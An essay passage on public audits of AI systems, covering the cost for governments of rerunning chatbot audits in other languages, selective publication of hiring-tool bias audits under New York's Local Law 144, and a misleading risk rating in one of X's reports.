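A government may need to run a published audit again itself, because an audit in English from London may miss how a chatbot behaves in Kiswahili in Nairobi. Kenya's regulator would also need to repeat the test if it wanted to check whether a fault had disappeared. Published prompts save the cost of writing a test, but somebody still has to pay for the replies, usually in dollars, and the same text tends to cost more in languages that models handle poorly.

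### Can a published figure be a shield?

Critics of audits worry that companies will use them to deflect criticism, and Local Law 144 gives this worry some support. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, which would be good news if every employer had to publish. But an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published figures could come mostly from employers with good results. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern, though they can't prove it without the missing audits.

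Vergnolle found that one of X's risk reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and described the controls as "managed". By January 2026, that rating would have badly misled anyone who trusted it.

Yet publication also gave Vergnolle something to hold X to, and Oregon and Virginia are now suing over the companies' public assurances. A company that publishes nothing is harder to catch in a false statement. The danger is greatest when the company chooses what to measure, releases only a summary and no one checks its work. New York could remove much of this danger by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if so, to publish the result or explain why the law doesn't apply. The city's inspectors could then use the declarations to decide which employers to visit first.
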